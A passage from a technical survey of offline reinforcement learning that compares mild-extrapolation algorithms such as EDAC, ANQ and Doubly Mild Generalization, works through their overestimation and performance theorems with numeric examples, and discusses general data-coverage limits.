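where $N$ is the number of proposals and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 18.3 with ten proposals and 86.7 with a hundred. More proposals find the best supported action more reliably, but they also give the maximum more chances to pick an implausible one. In tests on two locomotion datasets, the results changed little over a wide range of $N$.

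*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) again uses distance, lowering values only for actions clearly too far from the dataset for a reliable estimate. It keeps the network's own interpolated values inside and near the data. Of the methods that change values, it is the closest to mild extrapolation, and it requires defining how far from the data still counts as near.

### Differences within an ensemble

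Q-networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data will agree at recorded actions and differ more elsewhere, so the spread of their estimates can serve as a rough measure of distance from the data. Suppose three networks value a torque of 0.51, which is close to the recorded actions, at 58, 60 and 62, and a torque of −0.90, which is far from them, at 20, 55 and 90. The lowest estimates are 58 and 20, so a policy that picks the action with the highest minimum estimate chooses 0.51, even though −0.90 has the highest single estimate.

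*RORL* (2022) compares two ways of turning this spread into a training target for unseen actions. One subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each network's value, and the other takes the lowest value from ten networks. Taking the minimum involves fewer settings and did about as well on one Hopper dataset, but it was less stable across tasks. It greatly overestimated values on Walker2d's random data and underestimated them on the medium data for Hopper and Walker2d.

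Overestimation is possible because networks trained on the same data can be wrong in the same direction. Suppose two networks value the recorded torque of 0.5 at 50 and extrapolate linearly with slopes of 10 and 12. At a torque of 1.0 they predict 55 and 56, so a policy that maximizes the minimum would still move there. If the slopes were 10 and −10, the minimum would fall to 45 at 1.0 but only to 49.9 at 0.51.

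EDAC, which Gaon An and colleagues introduced in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021), deliberately creates this second situation. It uses the minimum over an ensemble in its targets and adds a training term that discourages the networks' value estimates from rising in the same direction in action space. The minimum then falls with distance from the recorded action. EDAC needs neither a radius nor a model of the behaviour policy, but it requires training a whole ensemble, and how quickly the minimum falls depends on the networks and the weight of the extra term.

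### A radius for each recorded action

The algorithm closest to the definition of mild extrapolation is adaptive neighbourhood-constrained Q-learning (ANQ). In *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) criticise penalties that tie the policy's probabilities to those of the behaviour policy. They prove that such a constraint limits how far the policy's return can exceed the behaviour policy's, and that this limit shrinks as the constraint tightens. The learner may therefore be unable to fully exploit excellent actions in a dataset that is mostly poor.

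ANQ instead allows the targets to use any action within a certain distance of a recorded one, and sets that distance separately for every recorded action:

$$\text{radius}(s,a) = \epsilon\, e^{-bA(s,a)}, \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, as in implicit Q-learning. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, the radius is 0.1 for an action of average quality, 0.037 for one with an advantage of 1, and 0.27 for one with an advantage of −1. The reasoning is that expert actions cluster tightly and leave little to gain nearby, while poor actions are more scattered, and searching more widely around them may find something better. With $b = 0$, all radii are equal.

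This rule searches most widely around the worst recorded actions. The Q-function need not be smoother there, and the contacts and falls that break the smoothness conditions may well be more common in poor data. The advantage estimate can also be wrong, for example after a lucky transition. Mao and colleagues reply that the program computes it only for recorded pairs, where estimates are relatively reliable, and that a rough estimate is enough.

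To find the best action in each neighbourhood, ANQ trains a network that takes a recorded pair and outputs a shift $\delta(s,a)$. The radius appears in this step as a penalty:

$$\max_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[Q(s,a+\delta(s,a)) - \kappa\, e^{bA(s,a)}\,\|\delta(s,a)\|\right]$$

The constant $\kappa$ replaces $\epsilon$, and the penalty grows in proportion to the distance instead of imposing a fixed radius. The best shift is therefore zero unless the learned value rises by more than $\kappa e^{bA}$ per unit of action. If it rises faster, the shift should continue until the slope drops to that level. Where the network extrapolates linearly, the slope does not drop, so the penalty alone would not stop the shift before the edge of the action range. Mao and colleagues found that the learned values rose as they lowered $\kappa$ and diverged in some runs.

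The rest of ANQ resembles implicit Q-learning. The network $V$ fits an expectile of the values at the shifted actions $a+\delta$, and the Q-network trains towards $r+\gamma V(s')$. The final policy imitates the shifted actions, with greater weight on the better ones. The values of unseen actions therefore enter the targets without being scaled down, though only through $V$.

Mao and colleagues also prove that, with enough recorded actions in a state, the neighbourhoods closely approximate the full range of actions the behaviour policy could take there. The number of actions required includes the factor $(2/\epsilon)^d$, where $d$ is the number of action dimensions. For the ant's eight joints and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that factor is 25.6 billion. Most recorded states come with one action, so the theorem helps explain the idea behind ANQ more than how ANQ behaves on such data.

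### Doubly Mild Generalization

Small errors remain even close to recorded actions, and bootstrapping compounds them. When Mao and colleagues designed Doubly Mild Generalization (DMG) in 2024, they therefore also limited the weight of unseen actions in the targets. They point to AWAC, an earlier algorithm that learns its policy by weighted imitation and does not try to go beyond the recorded actions. Its targets still give full weight to whatever action the policy outputs, so a careful policy alone does not keep the values of unseen actions out of the targets.

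In theory, DMG starts from a mildly generalised policy $\tilde\beta$, which can choose every recorded action and also unseen ones within the fixed small distance, written $\epsilon_a$. The target mixes the best value in this enlarged set with the best value among recorded actions:

$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\lambda \max_{a'\sim\tilde\beta} Q(s',a') + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'\sim\hat\beta} Q(s',a')\right]$$

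Here $\hat\beta$ is the empirical behaviour policy, so the second maximum covers only recorded actions. In the earlier example with a recorded action worth 50 and an unseen one valued at 60, the target was 50.5 without the unseen action and 60.4 with it. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the mixed value is 52.5 and the target is 52.975.

An error of 10 in the unseen action's value thus changes the target by 2.475 instead of 9.9. Mao and colleagues describe this as reducing the discount factor for generalisation from $\gamma$ to $\lambda\gamma$, while rewards keep their normal discount. The reduction applies when the error first enters the value of a recorded action. The error then moves back through the data with the ordinary factor $\gamma$ at each step. HUBL differs from DMG because it mixes recorded returns into the targets, which weakens bootstrapping itself.

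Neither maximum is easy to compute for continuous actions. In practice an expectile network $V$, as in implicit Q-learning, replaces the maximum over recorded actions, and the average value of the actor's own actions replaces the maximum over the enlarged set. The Q-network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi'}[Q'(s',a')] - \gamma(1-\lambda)V(s')\right)^2\right]$$

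where $Q'$ and $\pi'$ are slowly updated copies of the Q-network and the actor. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the loss of implicit Q-learning. With $\lambda = 1$ the actor's action supplies the whole target, as in TD3+BC.

The actor has to stay close to good recorded actions while it looks for better ones. DMG first reweights the recorded actions in each state in proportion to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$, so that better actions count for more. It then penalises the actor for departing from this reweighted distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. Apart from a scaling factor that differs between states, the objective becomes

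$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] + \nu\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[e^{\beta(Q'(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a|s)\right]$$

The paper has a minus sign before $\nu$, but its penalty implies a plus sign. A minus sign would train the actor to move away from the recorded actions.

The first term is the usual actor objective, and the second is the weighted imitation term from implicit Q-learning. For a Gaussian actor with fixed variance, $\log\pi(a|s)$ is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between $a$ and the actor's mean action. DMG's actor objective is then similar to TD3+BC's, except that it gives good recorded actions more weight than bad ones.

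A large $\nu$ keeps the actor close to the data. Suppose the learned value is $1-(a-0.6)^2$, the only recorded torque is 0.5 with an imitation weight of 1, and the actor's standard deviation is 0.1. The central torque is then 0.502 for $\nu = 1$, 0.517 for $\nu = 0.1$ and 0.567 for $\nu = 0.01$. As in TD3+BC, a steeper Q-function would move the torque further from 0.5. The distance $\epsilon_a$ from the theory does not appear in the program, and no value of $\nu$ guarantees that the actor stays within that distance.

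DMG's training procedure has these steps:

1. Set up five networks: the actor, the Q-network, the slow copies of both, and $V$.
2. Draw a batch of recorded transitions. The remaining steps use this batch, and the program repeats steps 2 to 6 until training ends.
3. Update $V$ towards an expectile of the slow Q-network's values at the recorded actions. No unseen action plays any part in this step.
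4. Update the Q-network towards the blended target. The slow actor picks an action in the next state, the slow Q-network values it, and $\lambda$ sets its weight against $V(s')$.
5. Update the actor to increase the learned value of its actions, with $\nu$ holding it near the better recorded ones.
6. Move both slow copies a small fraction of the way towards the current networks.

Because steps 4 and 5 have separate settings, a designer can let the policy explore values near the data while keeping those values almost entirely out of the targets. Some extrapolation remains even when $\lambda$ is 0, because the actor in step 5 still follows the Q-function beyond the recorded actions. Other in-sample methods can replace the expectile in step 3, and Mao and colleagues also combined DMG with SQL and XQL.

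### What blending does to a runaway value

In the one-state loop, the unseen action has $c$ times the learned value of the recorded one, and the correct value is 100. With a blended target the estimate settles at

$$w = \frac{1}{1-0.99\,(1+\lambda(c-1))}$$

as long as the denominator is positive.

| | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1.01$ | 10,000 | 133 | 100 |
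| $c = 1.03$ | diverges | 388 | 100 |
| $c = 1.05$ | diverges | diverges | 100 |

At $\lambda = 0.25$, blending prevents divergence for $c = 1.03$ but leaves the estimate almost four times too high. Blending raises the threshold for divergence from about 1.010 to about 1.040, but estimates still diverge above it. The actor's penalty therefore has to keep $c$ small by keeping the policy to actions whose values under the network are close to those of recorded actions.

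Blending also reduces the benefit of correct generalisation. If the unseen action in the loop earned a reward of 2 instead of 1, and the network generalised perfectly, always taking that action would return 200. With $\lambda = 0.25$, DMG would value it at 125.75, because every target gives three quarters of its weight to the recorded next action. The learner would still prefer the better action inside the loop. But one step earlier, it would choose a recorded alternative worth 150 over entering the loop, because it would value entering at about 124 when the true value is 198.

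The table below places the methods on both controls, with unrestricted TD3 for comparison.

| Method | How far the policy may move from recorded actions | How values of unseen actions enter the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | no deliberate move; it imitates recorded actions | not at all |
| AWAC | no deliberate move; it imitates recorded actions | at full weight |
| TD3+BC | a squared-distance penalty holds it back | at full weight, using the smaller of two estimates |
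| BCQ | up to $\Phi$ per dimension from a generated action | at full weight, leaning towards the smaller of two estimates |
| SPOT | a penalty on low behaviour density holds it back | at full weight |
| PRDC | a penalty on the distance to the nearest recorded pair holds it back | at full weight, using the smaller of two estimates |
| Conservative Q-learning | no direct limit | at full weight, after a penalty has lowered high values |
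| MCQ | no direct limit | at full weight, after training has pulled them towards the best imitated action |
| EDAC | no direct limit | at full weight, using the lowest estimate in the ensemble |
| ANQ | a penalty limits the shift from each recorded action, more strictly for better actions | at full weight, through an expectile |
| DMG | a penalty of strength $\nu$ holds it near good recorded actions | at weight $\lambda$ |
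| TD3 | no limit | at full weight, using the smaller of two estimates |

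## What does the theory of mild extrapolation guarantee?

Mao and colleagues prove four theorems about Doubly Mild Generalization (DMG). Two assume that learned values near the data are correct, while the other two allow for errors in those values. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) has since adopted DMG's blended target, so the theorems are relevant to more than one algorithm.

The theorems describe an idealised learner that computes both maxima in the blended target exactly and fits the target without error at every recorded pair. It then chooses the action with the highest learned value within distance $\epsilon_a$ of a recorded one. The real program only approximates these maxima. The proofs also contain some errors and unstated assumptions. The objections and repairs below come from working through the proofs step by step, not from a published critique.

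### If values near the data are correct

Mao and colleagues call the good case oracle generalisation, where training changes the value of every permitted unseen action as if the program had applied the DMG update there too. They justify this assumption with their theorem about a single gradient step, but the theorem shows something much weaker, that a neighbour's value moves roughly as a true update would have moved it.

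Under this assumption, training converges. If two candidate Q-functions differ by at most 10 at every permitted action, their maxima over any set of permitted actions also differ by at most 10, and so do blends of two such maxima. With a discount factor of 0.99, one update brings the two functions to within 9.9 of each other. Repeated updates shrink the difference toward zero, so every starting point leads to the same Q-function. Each update shrinks the difference by a factor of $\gamma$, not $\lambda\gamma$, because the blend doesn't change how rewards are discounted.

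The second theorem compares the resulting policy with the in-sample optimal one:

$$V^{\pi^*_{\text{DMG}}}(s) \ge V^{\pi^*_{\text{In}}}(s) \quad \text{for every recorded state } s$$

If DMG and in-sample learning start from the same Q-function, DMG's first target is never below the in-sample target, because the actions DMG permits include all the recorded ones. Raising the values that enter an update also cannot lower its result. DMG's values therefore stay at or above the in-sample values after every round, and the limit of DMG's values is at or above the in-sample limit.

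The published proof's formula for the limit (Eq. 35 in the appendix) is wrong because it leaves out the blend and uses only the maximum over the enlarged set. If the formula were correct, the learned value would equal the return that the policy earns. With $\lambda$ below 1, the learned value can be much lower than that return. In the variant of the one-state loop where the unseen action earned a reward of 2, DMG valued that action at 125.75, but the return from always taking it was 200.

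A standard policy-improvement argument rescues the theorem. Let $Q$ be the correct limit, with the blend included, and let $\pi$ choose the best permitted action in each state. Then

$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',\pi(s'))\right] \ge r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda \max_{\tilde\beta} Q + (1-\lambda)\max_{\hat\beta} Q\right] = Q(s,a)$$

because $\pi$ obtains the larger of the two maxima and the blend lies between them. Following $\pi$ for one more step before relying on $Q$ therefore gives at least $Q$. The same holds for two steps, three steps and so on, so the policy's true return is at least the learned value. That value is in turn at least the in-sample one. In the loop, the three numbers are 200, 125.75 and 100.

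The theorem guarantees that DMG does no worse than in-sample learning, but not that it does better. One step before that loop, DMG with $\lambda = 0.25$ chose the recorded alternative worth 150, as in-sample learning does, so it gained nothing there. It would enter the loop only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.52. If values near the data were correct, $\lambda = 1$ would be the best setting, so the only reason to choose a smaller $\lambda$ is that they may be wrong.

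### Next states without recorded actions

The good case has another problem, which the policy-improvement argument does not solve. Suppose that in some posture the recorded torque of 0.50 leads to a next posture that is in the dataset, but a torque of 0.51 leads to a slightly different one that is not. The DMG update at 0.51 uses the value of the best recorded action in that new posture, but the dataset has no actions recorded there, so the second maximum in the target is undefined.

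Mao and colleagues leave unseen states out of the analysis because the training targets never contain them. This is true of updates at recorded state-action pairs, but oracle generalisation also requires the result of an update at unseen pairs, which can lead to unseen states. For a robot with continuous postures, almost every unseen action would lead to one.

Both theorems hold if the dataset contains at least one action for every state that the permitted actions can reach. A dataset for a problem with a small table of states might meet this condition, but a typical robot dataset will not. When the condition fails, one has to assume that the network also gives correct values in states missing from the dataset, which goes beyond generalising from one action to another.

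### A ceiling on overestimation

For the bad case, Mao and colleagues apply the update only at recorded pairs and let the network determine all other values. They assume only that the learned Q-function is Lipschitz in the action with constant $K_Q$. If DMG and in-sample learning start from the same Q-function, then after $k$ rounds their values at every recorded pair satisfy

$$Q^k_{\text{In}} \le \hat Q^k_{\text{DMG}} \le Q^k_{\text{In}} + \frac{\lambda\,\epsilon_a K_Q\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^k)$$

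The proof first finds the most that one round can add to a target. The best permitted action lies within $\epsilon_a$ of some recorded action, so its learned value exceeds that of the best recorded action by at most $\epsilon_a K_Q$. The blend and the discount reduce this to $\lambda\gamma\epsilon_a K_Q$. The next round carries over $\gamma$ times the earlier excess and can add up to the same amount again. Summing these contributions gives the bound.

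In their benchmark experiments, Mao and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Suppose also that $\epsilon_a = 0.05$, $K_Q = 20$ and rewards range from 0 to 1, so that no return can exceed 100. One round then adds at most 0.2475. The possible excess reaches 15.7 after 100 rounds and approaches 24.75 as the rounds continue. A recorded action with an in-sample value of 50 could therefore have a learned value of nearly 74.75. With $K_Q = 100$, the ceiling on the excess is 123.75. For any $K_Q$ above about 81, the ceiling is larger than the range of possible returns and therefore gives no useful information.

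A steep slope at one recorded state is enough to make the ceiling useless, because $K_Q$ has to hold at every recorded state. In the earlier example of a robot stepping over an edge with noise in its motor, the expected return changed by up to 718 per unit of command. A network that learned this slope accurately would need a $K_Q$ of at least 718, and the ceiling would be about 890 even if every learned value were correct.

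The formula also depends on the network being Lipschitz. Mao and colleagues' 2025 paper on adaptive neighbourhoods instead uses the square-root bound that Li and colleagues derived for infinitely wide ReLU networks. Under that bound, staying closer to the data still helps, but by less than the 2024 theorem suggests. Suppose the state-action vector has length 1 and both bounds permit a change of 1 within a distance of 0.05. Reducing the distance to 0.0005 lowers the ceiling from 24.75 to about 0.25 with the Lipschitz bound, but only to about 1.79 with the square-root bound.

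### Overestimation compared with what?

The ceiling limits how far DMG's values can exceed in-sample values. Some of that excess is a correct improvement if the unseen action really is better. Mao and colleagues consider in-sample values relatively accurate because no unseen action enters their targets, but a lucky transition can still inflate them, and DMG would then start from the inflated value.

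The lower half of the inequality implies that DMG's value for a recorded action is never below its in-sample value, but this depends on exact maxima. In the implementation, the actor can output an action worth less than the best recorded one, and the target then includes that lower value.

Learned values at unseen actions can be compared with the true values only if the true values are also smooth. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) assumes this for an algorithm that lowers the value of a state-action pair in proportion to the pair's distance from the nearest recorded one. If this penalty is at least as large as the possible error at the unseen pair, the learned value does not exceed the true one.

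In the earlier example, where both Lipschitz constants were 10 and the error at the recorded action was 1, a pair at distance 0.05 needs a penalty of 2, or 40 per unit of distance. At distance 0.001, it needs 1.02, which is 1,020 per unit. No finite penalty rate works arbitrarily close to the data unless the recorded values are exact. Adding a fixed deduction to the distance penalty would avoid this problem, but it would lower values even for the nearest actions.

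### The one-state loop reaches the ceiling

The overestimation bound cannot be made tighter without further assumptions, because the one-state loop meets it exactly. In the loop with $c = 1.01$ and no blending, the recorded action's value settled at 10,000 and the unseen action's at 10,100. The correct value of both was 100. The two learned values differ by 100, so $\epsilon_a K_Q = 100$ whatever the distance between the actions is. With $\lambda = 1$, the ceiling on the excess is

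$$\frac{0.99 \times 100}{0.01} = 9{,}900$$

and adding the in-sample value of 100 gives 10,000. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the value settles at about 132.9. The two actions then differ by about 1.329, so the ceiling on the excess is 32.9, which again accounts for the whole result.

The theorem can predict little before training. Suppose a designer calculated $K_Q$ while the values were still correct, at 100 for the recorded action and 101 for the unseen one. Without blending, the difference of 1 would give a ceiling of 99 on the excess, and so a maximum value of 199. But the value would still rise to 10,000 during training. The network's slope grows with its values, so the ceiling rises as the overestimation gets worse.

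At $c = 1.03$ without blending, the values diverge, so no finite $K_Q$ holds for the whole of training and the theorem does not apply. Learned values also grew and diverged in several runs when Mao and colleagues raised $\lambda$ in their experiments. The bound cannot rule out this failure because it assumes a fixed $K_Q$.

Mao and colleagues' worst case is therefore the worst only among learned functions whose slope stays within a fixed limit. If the recorded action has a learned value of 50, a network that values an action 0.05 away at 500 would need a $K_Q$ of at least 9,000. The analysis for $K_Q = 20$ excludes that error by assumption.

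A limit in relative terms would be more useful. Suppose values are non-negative and the best permitted action never exceeds the best recorded one by more than a fraction $\rho$ of the latter's value. If training starts from zero, learned values at recorded pairs can then reach at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1+\lambda\rho)}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, provided that the denominator is positive. With rewards of up to 1, this is the formula for the blended loop with $\rho$ in place of $c-1$, so the loop's results become upper limits for any task that meets the condition. A designer can measure $\rho$ at sampled states during training, although a sample does not guarantee that the fraction is small everywhere or will remain so.

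A related proof by Yao and colleagues has the same weakness. They divide the error of one Bellman update into a sampling error and an error from unseen actions. They acknowledge that they cannot bound the second error if the policy moves too far from the behaviour policy. But they assume that learned values for the behaviour policy's own actions cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This limit holds for real returns, but a network can learn higher values, and the learned values in the loop exceeded the limit a hundredfold.

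### From values to performance

The last theorem concerns the return that the policy earns. For a sufficiently small $\epsilon_a$, Mao and colleagues claim that

$$J(\hat\pi_{\text{DMG}}) \ge J(\pi^*) - \epsilon_{\mathcal{D}} - \frac{C K_P\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_a$$

As before, $\epsilon_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the in-sample optimal policy's loss and $K_P$ is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities. $C$ is an unspecified constant. Mao and colleagues describe the result as guaranteeing a safe policy. It limits how far DMG's performance can fall below that of the in-sample optimal policy, but does not guarantee an improvement.

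The proof first tries to show that DMG chooses an action close to the best recorded one. Suppose it chooses an action close to an inferior recorded action instead. The chosen action's learned value can exceed the inferior action's by at most $K_Q\epsilon_a$, and overestimation may have raised the inferior action's value by up to the ceiling. If the best recorded action leads by more than these two amounts together, it has the higher learned value, and DMG would not have made that choice. The required lead in in-sample value is

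$$K_Q\epsilon_a\left(1 + \frac{\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

which is a rearrangement of the condition on $\epsilon_a$ in the appendix (Eq. 77). The following values are for $\lambda = 0.25$, $\epsilon_a = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$:

| $K_Q$ | Ceiling on overestimation | Lead that the best recorded action must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.19 | 6.44 |
| 20 | 24.75 | 25.75 |
| 100 | 123.75 | 128.75 |

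A lead of more than 25.75 on a scale of 100 is large for a single action. In many tasks, including AntMaze, the agent can often recover at the next step, so a poor choice does little harm.

If the best recorded action leads by 1 and $K_Q$ is 20, $\epsilon_a$ must be below about 0.0019. The limit would be 0.05 with $\lambda = 0$ and 0.0005 with $\lambda = 1$. The blend therefore helps here, even though $\lambda$ does not appear in the final performance bound. The condition must hold in every state with several recorded actions, so the smallest lead anywhere in the data determines how large $\epsilon_a$ can be.

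If the condition fails, the nearest recorded action is still at most 25.75 worse than the best one, by the same argument. But a policy that lost 25.75 at every step could lose 2,575 over the effective horizon of 100 steps, so this bound is uninformative for a return that cannot exceed 100.

The condition holds automatically where a state has only one recorded action, as in most robot data, but this does not make the guarantee much stronger. On a literal reading, the in-sample optimal policy would just repeat the recorded action in each such state. The theorem would compare DMG with that policy, and $\epsilon_{\mathcal{D}}$ would contain the whole difference between the recorded behaviour and the best possible policy.

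### The missing reward term

The next step of the proof calculates each policy's return from the states it visits, as if the reward depended only on the state. This is valid for PRDC, which penalises the distance to the nearest recorded pair, because Ran and colleagues define rewards on states alone. In DMG, however, rewards also depend on the action.

A simple example contradicts the published bound. In the task with one state and a reward of $1-(a-0.6)^2$, suppose the dataset contains only the torque 0.5. The in-sample optimal policy returns 99. If the learned values wrongly increase as the torque decreases, DMG with $\epsilon_a = 0.05$ chooses 0.45 and returns 97.75. Since the state never changes, $K_P$ is zero, and the published bound allows no loss relative to the in-sample policy. A smaller $\epsilon_a$ doesn't solve the problem, because every torque below 0.5 earns less than 0.5 does.

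The repair is to assume that the reward is Lipschitz in the action with constant $K_R$, as Mao and colleagues do in their theorem about a single gradient step. This adds $K_R\epsilon_a/(1-\gamma)$ to the loss that the guarantee allows. Between the torques 0.45 and 0.5, the reward changes by at most 0.3 per unit of torque, so the added term is 1.5, which covers the actual loss of 1.25.

### How different are the visited states?

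The remaining loss comes from visiting different states. The 2024 theorem leaves $C$ open, as does the lemma that it takes from Ran and colleagues. *Beyond Penalization* uses the same lemma in 2026 and also leaves the constant unspecified. In the 2025 paper, Mao and colleagues derive an explicit limit. Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$. The total variation distance between these shares for two policies that differ by at most $\epsilon_a$ in every state is at most

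$$\frac{\gamma K_P\,\epsilon_a}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

The derivation follows the two policies through one transition. Part of the difference in which states they visit comes from already being in different states, and the discount multiplies this part by $\gamma$. The rest comes from taking different actions in the same state, and $K_P$ bounds it. Solving for the total difference produces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

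With both repairs, the performance bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi_{\text{DMG}}) \ge J(\pi^*) - \epsilon_{\mathcal{D}} - \frac{K_R\,\epsilon_a}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma K_P\, r_{\max}\,\epsilon_a}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The last term contains the square of the effective horizon, which was hidden in the unspecified $C$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_a = 0.05$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the term equals $247.5\,K_P$. If $K_P = 0.1$, the two policies may spend up to 24.75% of their discounted time in different states, and the loss may reach 24.75. If $K_P = 0.5$, the limit is 123.75, and the bound is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 100 anyway.

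$K_P$ also has a different meaning in each paper. In the 2024 theorem, it limits the change in each next state's probability separately, while the 2025 derivation needs it to limit the sum of those changes over all next states. With 10,000 states and a limit of 0.001 on each, the sum could be as large as 10 per unit change in action, which would make the last term 2,475.

Deterministic systems have no finite $K_P$, however smooth their physics, so the performance bound gives no guarantee for a deterministic simulated robot. Mao and colleagues defend a small $K_P$ by pointing out that a small change in action often changes the next state of a physical system only a little. But that argument is about how far the next state moves, whereas $K_P$ limits how much the probabilities of next states change.

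A further difficulty is that the in-sample optimal policy has no recorded action in states outside the dataset. The 2025 proof avoids this by giving the comparison policy the same action as the learned policy in every such state. The limit on visited states is then correct, but the comparison policy is no longer purely in-sample. If the learned policy reaches an unfamiliar posture and makes the robot fall, the comparison policy would do the same there, so the proof does not count the fall as a loss.

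### Comparison with other guarantees

DMG's performance theorem has an advantage over the one for PRDC. Ran and colleagues bound the gap to the optimal policy partly by the largest distance, in any state, between the optimal action and the behaviour policy's action. If the controller applies a torque of −0.5 in one rarely visited state where 0.5 would be best, that distance is 1. With the explicit constant from 2025 and $K_P = 0.1$, it contributes 495 to the bound, even if the mistake hardly affects the return. DMG's $\epsilon_{\mathcal{D}}$ instead measures the return lost by the best recorded policy, so bad actions don't increase it if the data also contain good ones.

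PRDC's theorems also assume that the behaviour policy is Lipschitz in the state, which would make any two actions recorded in the same state identical. The data from the vehicle that steered either −0.8 or 0.8 around a post violate this assumption, although PRDC's nearest-pair penalty handles those data well. DMG's theorems do not require a smooth behaviour policy.

The theoretical argument against tying the policy's probabilities to those of the behaviour policy has limited force too. If the total variation distance between the two policies is at most $\delta$ in every state, the 2025 paper shows that the learned policy's return can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most

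$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, this bound equals $20{,}000\,\delta$, so it limits the improvement to less than 100 only if $\delta$ is below 0.5%. Under a looser constraint, the bound permits any improvement that the task allows and therefore cannot show that the constraint prevents the policy from using excellent actions in poor data.

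## What limits hold for every algorithm?

No algorithm, DMG included, can promise a gain from continuity alone. A task with a single decision shows why.

Suppose the best recorded action earns 0.6 and the reward changes by at most 2 per unit of action. An unseen action 0.1 away then earns between 0.4 and 0.8. A cautious learner, which ranks each action by the lowest reward it might earn, stays with the recorded one. A shorter step doesn't change this, because at a distance of 0.01 the range is 0.58 to 0.62, and its lower end is still below 0.6.

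A limit on curvature can justify a step beyond the recorded actions. Suppose the recorded actions 0.4 and 0.5 have rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, and the second derivative of the reward is at most $M$ in absolute value. A straight line through the two points gives 0.7 at the action 0.6, and curvature can lower that by at most $0.01M$. The reward there is therefore at least $0.7 - 0.01M$, which is higher than both recorded rewards if $M$ is below 10.

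More generally, let $g$ be the slope between two recorded actions a distance $D$ apart. A step of length $h$ beyond the better one gains at least

$$g\,h - \tfrac{M}{2}\,h\,(h+D)$$

which is positive as long as $h < 2g/M - D$. In the example, $M = 5$ permits steps of up to 0.3, while $M = 20$ permits none. For the earlier reward $1-(a-0.6)^2$, with recorded torques of 0.3 and 0.5 and $M = 2$, the formula guarantees a gain at every torque between 0.5 and 0.7. The largest guaranteed gain is at 0.6, the true optimum.

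A guaranteed gain therefore requires a known slope and a limit on how fast that slope can change, and both are hard to obtain. If the recorded values 0.5 and 0.6 could each be off by 0.05, the true slope could be zero, and no value of $M$ would guarantee a gain. With one recorded action per state, as in most robot data, the slope also has to be estimated from neighbouring states.

### How well do the data cover a policy?

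When decisions follow one another, errors also depend on how well the data represent the states and actions that the policy visits. Theorists usually measure this with a coverage coefficient. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on a state-action pair, and $\mu(s,a)$ the probability of that pair under the process that generated the data. The coefficient is

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

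If a policy spends 20% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 1% of the data, the coefficient is at least 20. If the policy uses a pair that the data process never produces, the coefficient is infinite. Some theorems require the coefficient to have a finite limit for every policy, a condition called concentrability. Others require this only for one good policy, a condition called partial or single-policy coverage.

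The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that without any such limit, no method can consistently improve on the behaviour policy from offline data alone. It recommends reporting an interval for a policy's value instead, like the range from 0.4 to 0.8 above.

The ratio ignores similarity between actions. A policy that always applies a torque of exactly 0.51 has an infinite coefficient even if the controller often applied torques very close to it. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure that takes the learner's candidate value functions into account:

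$$\mathscr{C} = \max_{f} \frac{\text{average squared Bellman error of } f \text{ where the policy goes}}{\text{average squared Bellman error of } f \text{ on the data distribution}}$$

This can be finite for unseen actions, provided that no candidate function fits the data well and is badly wrong where the policy goes. For example, suppose the data consist of the actions 0.4 and 0.5 in equal parts, and the Bellman error of every candidate function is a straight line in the action. A policy that always takes one action then has the following coefficient:

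| Action | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.50 (recorded) | 2 |
| 0.51 | 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 122 |
| −0.90 | 730 |

This coefficient is small for a small step outside the data and grows large as the step does. That result depends on the error functions being straight lines. If they only had to be Lipschitz, an error function could be zero at 0.4 and 0.5 but positive at 0.51, which would make the coefficient at 0.51 infinite.

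### Linear values can require exponentially many samples

Extrapolating over many steps can be unsafe even when a linear model of values is correct. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that every policy's Q-function is linear in $d$ known features and that the data cover all feature directions equally. Under these assumptions, every algorithm still needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value over $H$ successive decisions to within a constant error, whereas ordinary regression would need only a moderate number for a single decision.

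The task has $H$ levels, each with $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state. In an ordinary state, one action leads to the special state of the next level and the other leads to an ordinary state. The data contain both actions in every ordinary state but never include a special state. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states so that, under linearity, its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times theirs.

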